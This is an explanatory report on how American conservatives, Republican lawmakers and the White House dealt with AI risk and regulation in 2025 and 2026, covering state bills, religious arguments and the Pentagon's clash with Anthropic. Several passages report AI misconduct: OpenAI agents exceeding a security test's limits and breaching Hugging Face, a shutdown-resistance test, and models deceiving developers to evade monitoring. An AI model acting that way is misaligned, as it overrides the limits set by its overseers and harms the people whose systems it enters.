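The clearest link between a public warning and an official act comes from September 2026, when Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. Its AI agents had gone beyond the limits of a security test and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In his letter to Sam Altman, he wrote that more experts were "warning about the existential risks of AI" and cited three Anthropic researchers who had just said publicly that there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he gave OpenAI's own report on the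 breach as his reason for investigating, and he called the company's conduct "reckless".

In June 2025, Moran was already asking about AI that does its own research. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, he and Democrat Ted Lieu of California proposed a bill that included accredited outside auditors for AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The earlier warnings may have prepared him to see what the breach meant, but he and Lieu did not propose the bill until a real incident had occurred. The breach also weakened the most reasonable criticism of the 2025 articles, which was that AI systems misbehaved only in situations that researchers had invented.

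### The charge that companies profit from fear

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, offered a different explanation for the warnings, writing on X on October 14, 2025, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company or industry bends rules to its own benefit, for example by supporting requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

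He was responding to an essay in which Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Krishnan joined in, attacking an "AI safety industrial complex" that he accused of using its influence in California to impose laws on the whole country.

Several facts support the charge. Amodei had asked Congress to require practices his company already followed, so the rule would have cost Anthropic little, while a newcomer would have had to build the same procedures from scratch. OpenAI's Altman had gone further in 2023 by welcoming a licensing agency, which is a classic barrier to competitors. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. It could advertise itself to cautious customers as the responsible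 choice.

Roger McNamee, an investor and critic of the technology industry, suspects a different motive. He told Transformer that AI companies began talking about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their product look revolutionary. By his account, the warnings are aimed at investors, so they would help companies raise money even if no regulation passed. McNamee also saw no way for statistics applied to stored data to pose an existential risk. That view was already doubtful in 2025, when companies were connecting models to tools that let them act, and it is harder to defend after the Hugging Face breach.

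Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. His best point was that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and its revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to Anthropic but exempted nearly every startup. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers and that harming them would make no sense. He repeated that he preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

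The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups but a weaker one for mid-sized companies, which might one day become serious rivals and would have to comply as soon as they passed the threshold. But publishing a safety plan is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, far smaller than the cost of training a frontier model.

Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and he called for keeping American chips out of China. The lost revenue is stronger evidence of good faith than his support for chip controls, because those controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

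Sacks's claim about the states was the least convincing part of his case. The hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures that year ranged from deepfakes to children's chatbots, and legislators such as Angela Paxton of Texas wanted to protect children without any prompting from Anthropic. Anthropic did support a few laws about frontier models, and Sacks could fairly have held it partly responsible for those.

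Nearly everyone in the quarrel had money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI startups generally gain from light regulation. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that his firm had invested in the company. Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's side with a single word. In 2017 Musk had asked governors to regulate AI, and he was an early backer of the Future of Life Institute, but by 2025 he ran xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

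### How to tell the two accounts apart

The charge of regulatory capture combines two claims, that AI companies invented or inflated the danger and that they prefer rules that suit them. The first can be checked without knowing anyone's motives, by seeing whether people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success find the same problems, and they do. Palisade ran the shutdown test on a competitor's model, and OpenAI confirmed that bad training in a narrow area can affect unrelated behavior. Bengio, Hinton, Bannon and Beck have no obvious interest in protecting Anthropic from startups. Some warnings may still be exaggerated, but marketing cannot explain all of them.

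The second claim is more plausible and harder to settle. A company can sincerely fear a danger and still favor the remedy that costs it least. Asking for transparency rules in 2025 fits both accounts, because a worried company and a calculating one could each have done it. Other choices would tell observers more:

- A sincere company should accept rules that could stop its own products, such as a government power to block a release. A company seeking only an advantage should lose interest once the rule threatens its own revenue.
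- It should support ways to make compliance cheap for smaller developers, for example free government testing, since these preserve the safety benefit and remove the barrier.
- Its private discussions should match its public ones. Internal messages about how a proposed law would affect competitors would be the most direct evidence, and a congressional investigation could obtain them.

Other companies' behavior also suggests that safety rules do not mainly protect the largest developers, since most of those developers would then be expected to want them. In August 2025, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were among those pledging $200 million to super PACs that would oppose politicians skeptical of AI. They evidently expected regulation to hurt them more than it would protect them. Anthropic might still have expected to gain from regulation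 where they would lose, but it would have been an odd scheme, since it angered the White House and united most of the industry against the company.

By June 2026, Amodei was asking for binding rules that went beyond transparency, which meets part of the first test. A harder case came the following month, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition, and Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models.

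Open-weight models raise a real safety problem because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. They also threaten Anthropic's sales. Anthropic therefore has both a safety motive and a commercial motive to support restrictions, and its support would be little evidence of which was stronger. It would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting a proposal that applied the same safety tests to open and closed models and allowed any model that passed, provided it would still do so if a cheaper open rival could pass.

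## 2025 and 2026: what conservative writers, clergy and think tanks argue

Most conservative arguments about AI start from beliefs about God, tradition, self-government, the nation or the free market, and do not rely on AI companies' warnings. A conservative who distrusts everything Anthropic and OpenAI have said about danger can therefore still object to superintelligence. Some of these arguments would hold even if engineers solved alignment, while others depend on the chance that people lose control of AI.

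### God's image and the machine successor

Joe Allen rigged lights and sound for concerts until the pandemic shut down live events. He then traveled the country writing about the dangers of technology and joined Bannon's *War Room*, as Gold reports in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*. He now gives sermons against AI. His main target is transhumanism, the quest to "go beyond the human", as he puts it in Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*. Many religious conservatives share the argument behind this objection:

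1. God made people in his image, so human worth does not depend on intelligence or usefulness.
2. Some people who build AI want it to surpass humanity and eventually take its place.
3. Making such a successor claims a power that belongs to God, and treats human beings as a stage to leave behind.

The conclusion is that people must not build it.

In 2025, Owen Yingling, a University of Chicago student, collected examples for the magazine Compact of AI developers who want AI to succeed humanity. The computer scientist Rich Sutton told a conference in 2023 that people should embrace their succession by AI, and Google's former chief executive Larry Page called it the next stage of evolution. It is unclear how many developers agree. Jon Stokes, a Christian who runs technology at an AI startup, writes in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that many people in the industry, including him, dislike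 transhumanism.

Under this argument, building a successor is wrong even if it obeys its makers perfectly. The argument barely applies to an uncontrollable system that engineers build by accident, without wanting to replace anybody. Bannon, whom Stokes interviewed, raises both worries. He says that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God and that "now this is man doing it", and he also warns that "Once you're down this path, it can't be reversed".

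Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals and signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, draws a broader lesson from Genesis. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), he writes that ancient Near Eastern kings used the image of God to justify their rule, while Genesis gave that dignity to "slave and sovereign" alike. He concludes that lawmakers need advice from faith communities because the market alone will not protect children, truth or human dignity. His argument supports many kinds of AI law and applies equally to a chatbot that works as its maker intends.

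An evangelical letter to Trump, dated May 21, 2025, deals much more directly with control of AI. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez led the signers. Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. In the letter, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the signers object to uncontrollable machines but do not appeal to the image of God. Moore repeated that objection when he signed the October statement. The signers asked for an advisory council that would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

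They also wrote "We must win" about the AI race and said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. They could reconcile this with their opposition to autonomous superintelligence by racing to build only useful tools. But they did not explain what America should do if a rival started building superintelligence, which is when the two positions would conflict.

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. According to The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Leo holds that AI is not "inherently evil" but cannot be morally neutral, and he favors open intellectual property to keep a tiny, very rich group from controlling AI. Heritage Foundation scholars Swanson and Richards (2026) quote his call for "adequate regulatory tools" and his warning that "the issue is not limited to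 regulation" in *Technology and the Human Person*. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* credits him with grounding the debate in what it means to be human, which it says American politicians had not done.

The passages these American readers chose are about power, justice and human purpose, and none describes a machine escaping its makers' control. Leo's preference for openness could even make loss of control harder to prevent if it led companies to release more open-weight models. In November 2025, other faith leaders took up a separate cause, writing to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose preempting state AI laws. The advocacy group ARI (2025) published their letter.

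Some Christians reply that nobody can build a successor to humanity. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that people are exceptional because they can know and love God, which software will never do, so the transhumanist project is "ultimately futile". The institute still advises prudence, which is wise because a machine could shut down a power grid even if it could never take humanity's place before God.

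Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* offers a more ambitious reply, treating AI as an image of man, a good work of human hands and a gift for people to use in God's service. It also criticizes Christians who desperately try to prove that AI does not really reason or create, on the grounds that they have already accepted that human dignity depends on winning a comparison with machines. This is a strong reply to the fear of being surpassed, especially as AI acquires more abilities that people once thought uniquely human, but it leaves open whether a given system will do what its owners want.

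### Whose values a machine should keep

Religious conservatives have another reason to care about alignment, because someone has to choose the values a model is trained to follow. Stokes compares the last stage of training, when developers give a model its personality and moral assumptions, to old disputes over which books belong in a canon. He quotes OpenAI's admission that its method fitted a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its researchers and the workers it paid to rate answers. He thinks people in their twenties with engineering backgrounds are settling ancient moral questions for billions of users.

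Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute argues that developers should draw on religion when they shape a model's character. He cites Tim Hwang of the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, who found that giving a model scripture improves its scores on tests of moral reasoning. Hwang estimates that the leading models have been trained on about 15 English Wikipedias' worth of Christian thought, 100 to 1,000 times as much text as exists on alignment research. Drexel complains that most AI companies treat religious thought as background noise at best.

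This proposal bears more directly on how developers train a model than the other religious proposals do. But a higher score shows only that a model can find the answer the test rewards. It doesn't show whether the model will act on that answer when nobody is checking, which is the harder part of alignment. Secular tests of moral reasoning have the same weakness.

The alignment researcher David Manheim and a co-author made a secular case for a conservative vision of AI alignment in an online essay. They describe themselves as part of a conservative minority in their field. They define conservatives as people who respect existing rules until someone shows that a rule does harm, and liberals as people who distrust a rule until someone justifies it. They compare conservatives to parents and liberals to children, arguing that parents can only defend existing rules because a child who wins one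 exception can cite it forever.

The essay argues mainly against the hope that human values will converge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown up closer together. Manheim and his co-author think that values conflict permanently, and that limits, compromises and even some pain give life much of its meaning. They argue that an AI built to remove every frustration would also remove the boundaries that parents, churches and nations exist to keep. They would prefer AI that helps communities maintain their norms and manage disputes without eliminating the disputes.

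One of their readers pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposal does not require agreement, since the AI would act only where people's wishes overlapped. The reader also thought that if resolving conflict efficiently destroys human values, then markets, mediation and democracy must destroy them too. Manheim replied that he worried about a machine resolving people's conflicts without their involvement, and was not praising conflict as such.

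A harder objection was that people tolerate neighbors they disagree with partly because everyone depends on everyone else, and a system that can do all human work would end that dependence. Old norms would then survive only if an authority strong enough to resist competition enforced them, and few conservatives want such an authority. Manheim granted that if superintelligence arrives in the way people usually imagine, humanity as we know it will not survive. He said the essay was meant to ask what future to aim for, and that he did not yet have a plan for reaching it.

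Another reader thought the discussion premature, arguing that developers will probably build systems that follow instructions, so the urgent work is making sure they can do so, whatever the instructions are. Manheim answered that today's training methods instill values along with obedience, which makes it hard to postpone choosing the values. The evidence from Stokes supports Manheim, though a company must be able to make a model obey a shutdown command before it can make the model respect a community's traditions.

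### Prudence about untested change

Yingling wrote his Compact essay while the Senate was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. He recalled that during the Cold War, National Review sold buttons reading "Don't immanentize the eschaton!" The phrase, adapted from the philosopher Eric Voegelin, warns against trying to create heaven on earth through politics or grand projects. Yingling thought Republicans had joined such a project, because some of their allies in technology promise a paradise run by machines.

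Yingling makes the traditionalist argument that people learn slowly what works, and that customs hold more of this knowledge than any planner does. Large, fast changes destroy the knowledge and leave little time to notice mistakes. For this reason, the philosopher Michael Oakeshott advised conservatives to prefer "present laughter to utopian bliss". Yingling applied this advice to AI, which could change nearly everything within a few years.

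He wanted the moratorium to expire after two years so that Congress would have to keep pace with the technology, and he did not ask for a ban. He listed precedents for limited rules that Republicans had passed or signed, including a 2008 law against genetic discrimination in jobs and insurance, a law on websites that collect data from young children, and a 2018 law on foreign investment in sensitive technology.

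He wrote that AI models were doubling in scale about every nine months. At that rate, they would grow about sixfold in two years and about 10,000-fold in ten, which supports his choice of two years. Scale is not the same as ability or danger, but a legislature that stayed out of AI policy for ten years would then face an unfamiliar technology.

The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* calls the alignment problem "original sin in silicon", because machines made by flawed people may inherit their flaws and pursue goals "without moral restraint". The comparison is loose, since ordinary training can produce misaligned behavior without any rebellion against God, but it suggests a useful approach. The American founders did not expect to make rulers good, so they limited what rulers could do. For AI, this means building checks that still work if alignment fails.

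The essay also addresses states' rights, which had dominated the fight over the moratorium. The author applies subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should not do what a smaller one can do for itself. He would let states experiment with AI policy but leave existential risks to federal and international coordination, since no state can manage those alone. He adds, more plainly than most conservative essayists, that Americans have a duty to later generations and might therefore choose not to build some capabilities, "especially those which could escape our control".

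The best conservative reply is that prudence applies to laws too. Swanson and Richards warn policymakers against acting first and asking questions later, given the long history of well-meaning but misguided technology rules. A new regulator is also an untested change, and earlier repeal fights show that laws are hard to remove. But a bad AI law is easier to reverse than an AI system that no one can switch off, because Congress can repeal the law, even if slowly and with difficulty. The reply is much stronger for ordinary harms, where bad regulation and a failure to regulate are both reversible.

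### Who gets to decide

Bannon says the question that matters is "Who controls the country?" He told Stokes that either the "tech bros" would run things or the American people would. According to The American Conservative, he fears "technofeudalism", a future in which rich technology companies use AI to control ordinary people. His argument is that a decision affecting everyone needs everyone's consent, but a few executives are now making such a decision about AI, and voters can neither remove those executives nor follow what they are doing. He concludes that government has to take the decision away from the executives.

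Hawley has made the same argument since the 2023 hearings. In his 2025 conference speech, he stressed the jobs workers would lose. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, adds that "Even the technology's builders can't tell us where this is going". That is close to a point about control, although he goes on to discuss harm to children, workers and communities.

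In May 2026, more than 60 populist Trump allies, including Bannon, Brendan Steinhauser and the activist Amy Kremer, urged the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, Axios reported. That requirement would be stricter than the rule Trump had revoked. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has also commissioned polls on AI, has focused on families and work. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology program, wants conservatives to ally with labor unions because unions have long experience of dealing with new machines.

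Stokes responds to the populists as a fellow conservative who shares their fear of concentrated power. Like Sacks, he suspects that AI companies' warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, and he proposes open technology that anyone can run and modify on a laptop. He also criticizes Bannon for warning that AI is draining aquifers. By Stokes's figures, American data centers together use about 0.2% of the country's fresh water.

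Open technology will appeal to anyone who distrusts Washington as much as Silicon Valley, but it is a safe remedy only if no model is dangerous enough to need recalling. Stokes can assume that none will be because he does not believe in superintelligence. Bannon does believe in it, so giving everyone the technology would not reassure him.

### The 2025 National Conservatism Conference

Conservatives brought these arguments to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in early September 2025. About 1,200 people attended, including administration staff, and the speakers included Hawley, the budget director Russell Vought and the intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard. Vance had given speeches at the conference before he became a senator.

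Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, gave a 15-minute talk titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". He began with the risk of human extinction, which he puts well above 50%, but moved on because he had found that many people were "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction and thought it too speculative. He spent most of the talk describing what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion if humanity survived.

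He argued that AI tutors would teach children the values of secular Californians. He also argued that permanent unemployment would make every family a ward of the state, that artificial partners would make human ones seem dull, and that developers would worship the machine as a god. He compared AI systems to immigrants who multiply without limit and never assimilate. He wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide, and the public to treat its developers as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith".

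Miller thought the talk had gone well. People asked good questions, conservative media followed up, and Joe Allen interviewed him for *War Room*. Online, where most readers were already worried about AI, one asked whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, and said that pretending to would be disrespectful to his listeners. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. He did not mind modest genetic selection but opposed replacing humanity with machines.

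Another reader disputed Miller's claim that the more people know about AI, the more they fear it, pointing to the many well-informed engineers who keep building it. Miller conceded that he should have specified knowledge of AI risk and safety. The narrower claim is easier to defend but proves less, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend years studying its risks.

Other speakers seldom discussed loss of control. Mike Benz talked about AI and censorship. Rachel Bovard, a conservative strategist, called transhumanism a threat to human dignity "straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell", according to Stokes. She also praised AI as a tool for medicine and transport and told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch". In a later interview with Stokes, she described AI as a possible portal for evil, a different fear from Miller's. Toscano attacked the government's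 reason for speeding up, which he summarized as "To beat China, you must be willing to part ways with everything".

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, defended the industry and compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller took the microphone and told him that AI developers shared almost none of the conference's beliefs. Bannon closed by calling AI "a bottomless pit" and saying that nobody understands its downside. The crowd burst into applause when he said he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people.

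The conference showed that hostility to AI companies had become respectable among people close to the administration. It is weaker evidence of concern about alignment, because the man who most wanted to warn about extinction judged that this audience would respond better to something else. The audience's applause for Bannon suggests he was right.

### Two races, and the objection about China

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who once worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, had made an argument aimed at national security hawks that June. He told the House committee on competition with China that the United States is in two AI races. One is with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and he said America can win it. The other is a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation".

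He argued that a superintelligence without guardrails could destroy power grids or develop incurable viruses whichever country built it, so finishing first would not protect the winner. He concluded that this race "cannot be won – only survived". He recommended that America protect its technology from Chinese theft and purchase, and promote it through deregulation and faster use by the military and allies. He also recommended preparing for superintelligence, including through narrow talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing.

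Under Beall's argument, a hawk can be tough on China and still take loss of control seriously. But the commercial race and the race to superintelligence use the same chips, companies and models, so deregulation meant to win the first would also bring superintelligence closer. Beall did not tell the committee where one race ends and the other begins. A limit on the largest training runs, or on AI systems that do AI research, could mark the boundary, but either would also slow America's commercial progress to some extent.

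The usual objection is that China will continue if America slows down. Swanson and Richards write that calls for a pause conflict with the need to stay ahead of adversaries. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, writes that by September 2026 the White House and its allies had made beating China their "master rationale" for opposing limits. The strongest version of the objection is compatible with believing that superintelligence is dangerous. If someone is going to build it, the argument goes, a free country with careful engineers should do so before a dictatorship does, and a country that stops alone gives up its influence over how anyone builds it.

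Miller answered this in his conference talk by saying that the two countries are racing off a cliff, and that once both governments see it, neither will be tempted to break an agreement to stop.

Whether he is right depends on the probability, *p*, that each government assigns to a superintelligence obeying its builder. Suppose a country values winning with an obedient system at *W*, both countries stopping at *S*, and losing control at zero. If China stops, America gains by racing only when *p* × *W* is greater than *S*. If American leaders value victory twice as much as mutual restraint, they will be tempted to race if they put *p* above one half. If China keeps going, America gains little by stopping alone, because the Chinese system may escape control anyway or may obey Beijing.

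An agreement could therefore hold if both governments were pessimistic about control and could check on each other. Miller's claim that nobody would want to cheat is true only of governments about as pessimistic as he is. By the same calculation, progress in alignment research makes racing more attractive because it raises *p*, so the research does not remove the need for the verification that Beall wants.

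### The case for building faster

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, has defended what he calls permissionless innovation for more than a decade, including in a book of that name. He thinks government should let people experiment by default and step in once there is evidence of a problem. He argues that nobody can foresee the best uses of a new technology, and that rules written around worst-case scenarios keep the best outcomes from happening. In his view, courts and existing laws on fraud, defective products and discrimination can deal with harm when it occurs.

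The internet is good evidence for this view, as are the many technologies whose early critics now look foolish. But the argument assumes that society can recover from its mistakes. Musk raised that objection with the governors in 2017, and Thierer's approach can't be defended well against it unless the chance of an unrecoverable mistake is very small. Many of his allies think it is, so the disagreement is largely about facts.

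*Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner that September, criticized Democrats for closely following AI executives who wanted regulation and a slowdown. Weak AI would indeed be costly. Swanson and Richards cite an estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in data centers, computing and power over five years, and much of that money will be lost if the systems disappoint. They also expect AI to raise wages through higher productivity and to make health care less of a burden. Every year of delay would postpone those gains, which would come too late for some patients.

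Both risks can be real, because how capable a system is and how well people can control it are different things. A company could build a very capable system that it cannot correct, or a reliable one that does too little to repay the company's investors. Doescher's thesis is a good argument against rules that make AI less useful, but not against spending money to make powerful systems controllable.

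Heritage's June 2026 paper is near the middle of this debate. Swanson and Richards mainly describe the subject, and they propose less than Heritage's reputation might suggest. They take the coming changes seriously and reject both transhumanism and hostility to all technology. On safety, they want "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards", with no pause and no global controls, but they do not specify what these would require of companies. They are firmer about protecting children and about the damage a patchwork of state laws could do.

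They also write that worries about safety nearly halted AI under Biden. That is hard to believe, since companies kept releasing stronger models in those years.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar affiliated with the Cato Institute, made the most detailed proposal from the pro-development side. In *The End of the AI Binary* (May 2026), he argued that a person can want AI everywhere as soon as possible and still want the government to examine the most dangerous models first. British government tests had found that unskilled attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 for extensive cyberattacks, and American hospitals, banks and the Navy had poor defenses. Frazier concluded that the public needs working hospitals and dams more urgently than access to the best hacking tools.

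He set conditions for mandatory vetting. He argued that only Congress can create it, because the Defense Production Act was never meant for it and years of inaction by Congress do not give the president that power. He also said that CAISI would need far more money and expert staff, and that any law should expire or come up for review on a fixed schedule so that it does not keep guarding against old threats. These conditions are very close to what Republican critics of Biden's order had asked for, and would give those critics a lawful way to support testing.

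Frazier wrote about people misusing AI and barely discussed loss of control. But an office with the staff and authority to test for cyberattacks could also test whether a model resists correction, if Congress told it to.

### Which arguments support work on alignment

Only some of these arguments would weaken if a company could prove that its superintelligence would always obey it. Beall would have much less to fear from an American system, and the evangelical letter's objection to machines nobody can control would no longer apply. Allen would object as much as before, and Bannon might object more, because an obedient superintelligence would give its owner the power he fears.

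| Argument | Reason to work on alignment | Other limits it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People must not build a successor (Allen) | None, because an obedient successor is still forbidden | A ban on superintelligence |
| Human dignity comes from God (Kim, Pope Leo) | Indirect, through a general concern for human good | Child protection, less concentrated power |
| No machines that nobody can control (May 2025 letter) | Direct | An advisory council |
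| AI should learn better values (Drexel, Manheim) | Direct, though mostly about which values to choose | Few |
| Large changes need caution (Yingling, The American Mind) | Direct in The American Mind, weak in Yingling | Short time limits, restraint in what companies build |
| The people should decide (Bannon, Hawley) | Weak, unless the public also controls the system | Approval before release, protection for workers |
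| Superintelligence is its own race (Beall) | Direct | Export controls, a treaty with China |
| Test the most dangerous models (Frazier) | Possible, if the tests cover loss of control | Delayed release of hacking tools |
| Experiment by default (Thierer) | Only where companies find it worth paying for | Almost none |

The most popular arguments among conservatives mostly include weak or indirect reasons to work on alignment, but people who hold them could still vote for a law that helps alignment. The approval process that Bannon and Steinhauser requested would delay a model that failed a test for loss of control, but only if the law required that test. A ban of the kind Allen's argument supports would give researchers more time, though the argument includes no reason to fund them.

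## January to August 2026: Republican states and White House orders

In late January 2026, a Utah House committee endorsed a bill that would have required AI companies to plan for losing control of their models. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, as were nearly all the people whose support he needed.

### Utah's bill on frontier models

The bill covered developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took 10^26 or more computing operations to train, about the same threshold as Romney's bill. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model might contribute to one by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading control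 of the frontier developer or user".

The bill would have required each company to publish a plan for these risks and follow it. Companies would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and tell the state every three months about risks from models they were using internally. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A separate part of the bill would have required child protection plans for popular chatbots.

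Fiefia talked mostly about children. On the House floor he told the story of Adam Raine, the teenager whose father had testified at Hawley's hearing. Focusing on children was sensible politics, since Trump had promised in his December order to spare state laws on child safety.

On February 12 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo calling the AI transparency bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". According to a source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would satisfy them. The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies was skeptical, pointing out in KUER's *Trump is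 pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) that David Sacks had also pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China.

The House majority leader then had the bill set aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). There is good but mostly circumstantial evidence that White House pressure stopped it. The bill stalled at the start of February, before the memo but around when the private calls began. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. He also promised that a separate bill on companion chatbots would go ahead.

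A week after the memo, Governor Spencer Cox objected that "regulation should be left to the states". He said, though, that he would get involved if a company were selling sexualized chatbots to Utah's children, but not if it were developing a model to compete with China. He was defending a state power that the December order had already promised to respect, and he offered little defense of Fiefia's rules for frontier models.

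Some Republican legislators in other states objected to officials pressing states to abandon bills "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs", in a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026). That spring, the Democratic legislature in Illinois passed a stricter bill than Utah's that required outside audits.

### Florida's chatbots and data centers

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida warned that AI could bring "an age of darkness and deceit", but his "AI Bill of Rights" did not regulate frontier models. Caputo (2026), in *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*, describes its main provisions: companion chatbots could not talk to minors without a parent's consent, they would have to remind users that they were not human, and companies that broke the rules could face fines of $50,000.

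The Florida Senate overwhelmingly passed DeSantis's AI safeguards bill in March, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, declined to bring it up. DeSantis called a special session in late April, where the Senate passed the bill again and Perez again declined to bring it up. The White House had contacted Perez to argue against the bill and put similar pressure on legislators in Missouri and Tennessee, according to *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026).

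The White House probably mattered less in Florida than in Utah. A source close to the House leadership told Mitchell that Perez already thought the federal government should lead on AI, and his chamber was resisting most of what DeSantis wanted anyway. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors fast AI development, endorsed Perez a week before the special session, which was too late to explain a position he had taken months earlier.

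Perez said that neither Trump's December order nor the proposed federal legislation invited states to produce "50 different proposals". In March the White House had issued a legislative framework, a step toward the national law that the December order had told its advisers to draft. The framework was not binding, because only Congress could enact it, but state leaders who disliked an AI bill could now say that Washington was about to act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) was already reporting on March 11 that AI bills were failing to advance in Republican-led states while the White House pressed for a national standard. The administration was getting some of the effect of the failed moratorium without a vote in Congress.

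DeSantis did get a law on data centers, which he signed on May 7. It had passed the Senate 31-6 and the House 92-16, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). The law is meant to keep the cost of powering large data centers off other customers' bills, and it adds rules on water use, local land-use authority and disclosure. In March, the White House had announced its own pledge to protect ratepayers, so Republicans could vote for the bill without defying the president.

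### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While the administration was telling states not to regulate AI companies, it was also threatening Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give in by that Friday. The government had traditionally reserved that label for foreign companies suspected of espionage. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might also use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs. Republicans had accused Biden of abusing the same law when he used it only to collect information from developers.

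Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth went ahead with the designation. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* called it the largest regulation ever imposed on an American AI company. Few Republicans in Congress said so. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, called the public fight "sophomoric" and said Congress should have a say if a tool could lead to mass surveillance. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Pentagon had other suppliers. Brian Mast of Florida, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted every American AI company "in our toolbox" against China. Mike Rounds of South Dakota was waiting for a briefing. None of them argued that a company should be able to limit what the military does with its model.

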